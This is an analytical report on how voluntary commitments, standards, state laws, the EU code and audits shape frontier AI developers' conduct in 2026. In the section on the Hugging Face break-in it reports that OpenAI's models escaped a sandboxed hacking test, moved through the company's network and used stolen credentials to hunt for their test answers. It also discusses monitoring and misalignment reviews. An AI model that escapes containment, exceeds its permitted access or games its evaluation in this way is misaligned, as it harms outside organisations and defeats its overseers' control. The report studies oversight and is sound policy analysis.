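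Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Zuckerberg replied to doubts about the accord that it "is a start" and not the only thing the companies will ever do. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration prefers working with companies to regulating them. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the accord as a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

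The case for starting with a voluntary text is stronger than it may look, because Congress was at an impasse and six rivals agreed in a single day to outside audits that no federal law required. If the audits take place, legislators can later copy arrangements that companies have shown to be workable. But CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the signing came amid growing calls for tighter guardrails, and a promise that relieves such pressure can delay a law. The companies' record on earlier promises is a better guide to what they will do with this one than its wording is.

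### Smaller developers and everyone else

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Cohere is one of the 12 companies that had published a safety framework by April 2025, so treating his complaint as simple hostility to safety work would be unfair.

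Cost is part of the problem. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, that would be 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $100 billion in sales, but 5% for one with $100 million. Developers of open models have a further difficulty, because they can't follow a rule that requires constant monitoring of users once anyone can download the model.

The planners of the Standards Authority expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first evaluations and to include them only if their models reached a set level of capability. A threshold based on capability is fairer than one based on size, and it spares firms whose models are not dangerous. But the authority would write the tests that determine which models reach the threshold, and its three founders would have more influence over those tests than the other companies that might become subject to evaluation. It would help if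 companies could appeal to a body outside the industry, as brokers can to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

In August 2026 the White House and several developers agreed on a separate voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models, and its secrecy makes the suspicion worse. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it. Smaller companies do not know which models it covers, what its thresholds are, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful systems. The director of the National Security Agency chooses the models, using a method that may be classified. The framework may well contain the kind of capability threshold that the public texts lack, but outsiders cannot check how strict it is or whether companies observe it.

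Civil-society groups have less of a role than small companies. They cannot join the Frontier Model Forum and have no part in the accord's audits or meetings. None of the six people named as possible leaders or advisers of the Standards Authority comes from a consumer, labour or civil-rights group. The INCITS project invites them, though taking part will require the same time and travel as any other standards committee.

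Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some of this work among specialists. A full account of how a model helped volunteers with a laboratory task might also help a terrorist, and a jailbreak is most dangerous before anyone has fixed it. These dangers justify restricting the details of tests, but not letting companies decide in private how much risk the public should bear. People don't need to know virology to have a view on whether a 1 in 500 chance of a mass-casualty attack is too high.

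## Whether the work changes what developers do

The first deadlines in the White House accord fall on 31 December 2026, so nobody knows yet whether the companies will keep it. But developers have made promises about catastrophic risk since 2023, and events in 2026 tested several of them.

Legislators or judges can borrow from a voluntary document, and a developer can test, secure or withhold a model differently because of it. Influence on the law is easier to trace, because statutes are public and most of a developer's decisions are not.

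### Standards in Californian and New York law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws place their main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it.

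California's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same list, but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each item. The maximum Californian fine in the table comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

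| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Use of standards and best practice | Describe the approach | Describe it in detail |
| Changes to the framework | Publish them with a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue under the law | The attorney general | The attorney general |

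Neither law requires developers to follow any standard. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it has studied ISO/IEC 42001 and uses the parts that suit it. But breaking its own framework is a violation, which gives it a reason to keep the promises it makes there and to make fewer of them.

Both laws can give outside guidance more force, but only for incident reports. State officials may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting rules are equivalent to the state's own or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow that document, and it breaks state law if it later fails to comply. Guidance from NIST's centre, which has been working on AI incidents, could become binding this way.

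New York and California both considered stricter rules than they enacted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised New York's RAISE bill for requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended Act replaced that rule with disclosure duties. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits, due to start in 2030, from SB 53 to address opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a federal law that would let agencies begin formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. Neither state has given its agencies that power.

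Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the company denied this. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so the group cannot take OpenAI to court itself.

### How the EU enforces its code

The EU has much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine is $15 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. But the Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

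The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects developers either to have signed the code of practice or to be meeting its three chapters by other means. The voluntary code has thus become the normal way to answer a regulator. In late July, just before the Office's new powers began, OpenAI explained how its practices fit the code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). OpenAI had signed the code a year earlier, so the timing suggests that enforcement mattered.

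The regulator had only 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and people who work with developers can report violations through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's first months of enforcement will determine whether developers take the code seriously or treat it as a gesture.

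### Voluntary standards in a negligence case

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that US courts can already give standards some force without a new statute. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and judges often look at customs and standards to decide what was reasonable. If a model contributed to a disaster and its developer had ignored NIST's framework, the victims' lawyers could cite that as evidence of negligence.

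A developer that ignored a standard might still be liable even if its rivals had ignored it too. In 1932 an American court found that a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost because the boat lacked one.

As an example of how this reasoning might apply to AI, suppose a monitor that can halt an agent costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 2%. It prevents $10 million of expected loss, five times its cost, so a court could find it unreasonable not to use one. For loss of control, however, experts on both sides would be guessing at the percentages.

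Vague standards also weaken the argument. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so a developer could present a record of that decision as evidence that it had been careful. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company only up to the value of its assets. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear power, where American law caps liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry, although an accident could cost far more.

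New York's law leaves this route open. It gives victims no right to sue for breaches of the law itself but preserves their rights under other laws. In Europe, a proposed directive on AI liability would have defined the duty of care for these cases, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

### Scores for the 2023 White House promises

The best systematic evidence on developers' conduct concerns eight earlier commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and labeling AI-generated content.

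*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies on zero. It is worrying to find so little evidence of this protection, because a thief who copies a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

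The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. This does not show that membership improved their conduct, because all six also signed in the first round and most have large staffs to write reports. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, which may explain part of its low score.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that has excellent security but keeps the details secret would score the same as one with no security. A company could also earn a point for a published claim that no outsider had checked. Only ten of the 30 indicators concern testing for dangerous abilities, sharing information and protecting model weights, the commitments closest to catastrophic risk, so a company could miss all ten and still score 67% overall.

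The scores also cannot measure what the companies would have done without the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a public report on what each company did, partly to clarify whether the company changed its behaviour at all.

### Newer scores, and certificates

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers nine leading developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the latest index, from 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. All four companies, counting DeepMind as part of Google, were among the top six in the earlier scores. A developer can therefore publish more than its competitors and still back away from a promise to pause, which would be its most expensive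 promise to keep.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is even weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. In the following two years, the company dropped its promise to pause, and its models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The standard requires neither a pause nor a sealed test environment, so neither event means the certifier made a mistake. A certificate suggests that someone is responsible for managing risks and keeping records, which would help an investigator after an accident.

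### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a third version without that promise.

The policy had partly worked. Anthropic (2026) writes that it built better filters for dangerous chemical and biological material because it needed to comply with the policy, and that it activated the full set of safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but no accident or law had forced it to act, so it is good evidence that a voluntary policy can change what a developer does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic also believes the principles behind these policies informed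 SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code.

The promise gave way when keeping it looked likely to become very expensive. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
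- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The policy's higher levels might have needed security against the most capable states, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".
- **Little help from governments.** American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, so rivals were under no pressure to match Anthropic's restraint.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

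Observers disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, points to a footnote in the old policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. It adds that Anthropic did not correct the widespread impression that the promise was binding. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic made the change before it reached the higher levels, so nobody found out whether it would have paused.

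No outside standard prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment. SB 53 requires at most a published justification for such a change, and Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its legal duties. In place of the pause, it promised risk reports every three to six months, a public list of safety goals, and an effort to match any competitor's better safeguards at comparable cost. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to value the reports, which cover some models that only the company's staff use. They still worry that other developers will drop similar commitments without issuing such reports.

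Anthropic's version list shows three more revisions by the end of May 2026. No formal standards body could work that quickly, but a promise that can be revised so fast may not last long enough for anyone to test it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. It ran them in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software. KQED reports that, according to OpenAI, the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

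Hardly any rule clearly applied. California requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but KQED notes that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. New York defines reportable incidents in a very similar way, so its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference. The Partnership on AI's checklist for models in closed development includes neither monitoring nor incident reporting.

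OpenAI had signed the EU code, which does cover loss of control. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has said that in its first requests it asks developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so it is unclear whether the code's duties applied.

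OpenAI still changed its conduct quickly. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation a week later. California's attorney general also opened one, and he already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its corporate restructuring. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had several reasons to act quickly.

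### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's risk reports several times. METR (2026) reviewed a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version from March, and expected Anthropic to include the revisions in the public text. In the same months, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's new policy requires outside review only under certain conditions, which the company said in February its models did not yet meet, so these reviews went beyond what it had promised.

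Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

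The reviewers saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. But readers had to trust that Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review too.

The next review had better terms, since METR received extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this doubt but could not make the company respond.

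In October Anthropic also gave six METR staff company computers, desks and almost the same access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this in September, after the summer's incidents. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. The last objection is the hardest to meet by voluntary means. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors get their powers from the law.

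### What an auditor would need to see

In all three cases, outsiders depended on what the developer chose to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that use developers' private information to check their safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Publishing more information would not be enough, because some details are rightly secret and others need an expert to interpret them. The paper's contributors include O'Keefe and Anderljung, who had warned years earlier that standards neglected transformative AI, and staff of several organisations that evaluate models and would gain work from audits.

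Suppose a developer states that it monitors all its AI agents. An auditor reading public documents can confirm only that the developer made the statement. If she can use the system, she can make an agent misbehave and see whether the monitor reacts. She needs internal logs and staff interviews to learn whether some agents run unmonitored or people ignore the alarms.

Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much confidence they justify:

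- **Level 1** matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **Level 2** involves more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the whole organisation. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

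Auditors would need more access at higher levels, including access to the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. They would also examine models that a company uses only internally, which an audit of released products would miss. Each finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed, since a new version of a model can make a report misleading within days.

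Brundage and colleagues worry about who pays the auditor, as do the AI evaluators who published their conditions in September. They recommend standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit overseer that would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape control, and companies do not make standardised claims about it that anyone could verify. An auditor would be using its own opinion to certify the company's. She would rather companies published their evidence, so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be.

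Her objection is strong against certifying that a model is safe, but weaker against auditing plain facts. An auditor does not need a theory of loss of control to find out whether a test environment can reach the internet, whether anyone watches the agents inside it, or whether the company ran the tests it promised. Those were among the most important questions at OpenAI in July.

### Incidents, laws and customers

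The events of 2026 lend support to a simpler explanation, that developers respond to accidents, laws and buyers, and standards matter little. The evidence is strongest for accidents. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents, and no standard had changed in the meantime. The evidence is next strongest for laws, since Anthropic wrote its separate compliance framework to meet statutory duties.

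The case that customers change what developers do is much weaker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could demand audits when they buy AI, and that insurers could encourage them, but these are only proposals. Competition for customers seems to have pushed Anthropic the other way in February.

Even when an accident or a law prompts developers to change, existing texts may influence what they change to. The Commission's questions after the break-in were about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, which the EU code already covered. California and New York could draw on the safety frameworks that developers had been publishing for two years. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 do not fit the simpler explanation that accidents and laws drive change, because the company's own policy came first.

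Comparing Meta with the developers that signed the EU code is one way to separate the code's influence from that of the AI Act. Meta refused to sign but has the same duties under the Act. If its tests and safeguards were as thorough as the signatories', the law would account for most of any change in what developers do. If they were much weaker, the code might be adding something, although a company that refuses to sign probably differs from the others in further ways. The comparison would require internal information from both Meta and a signatory, which only the AI Office can currently demand.
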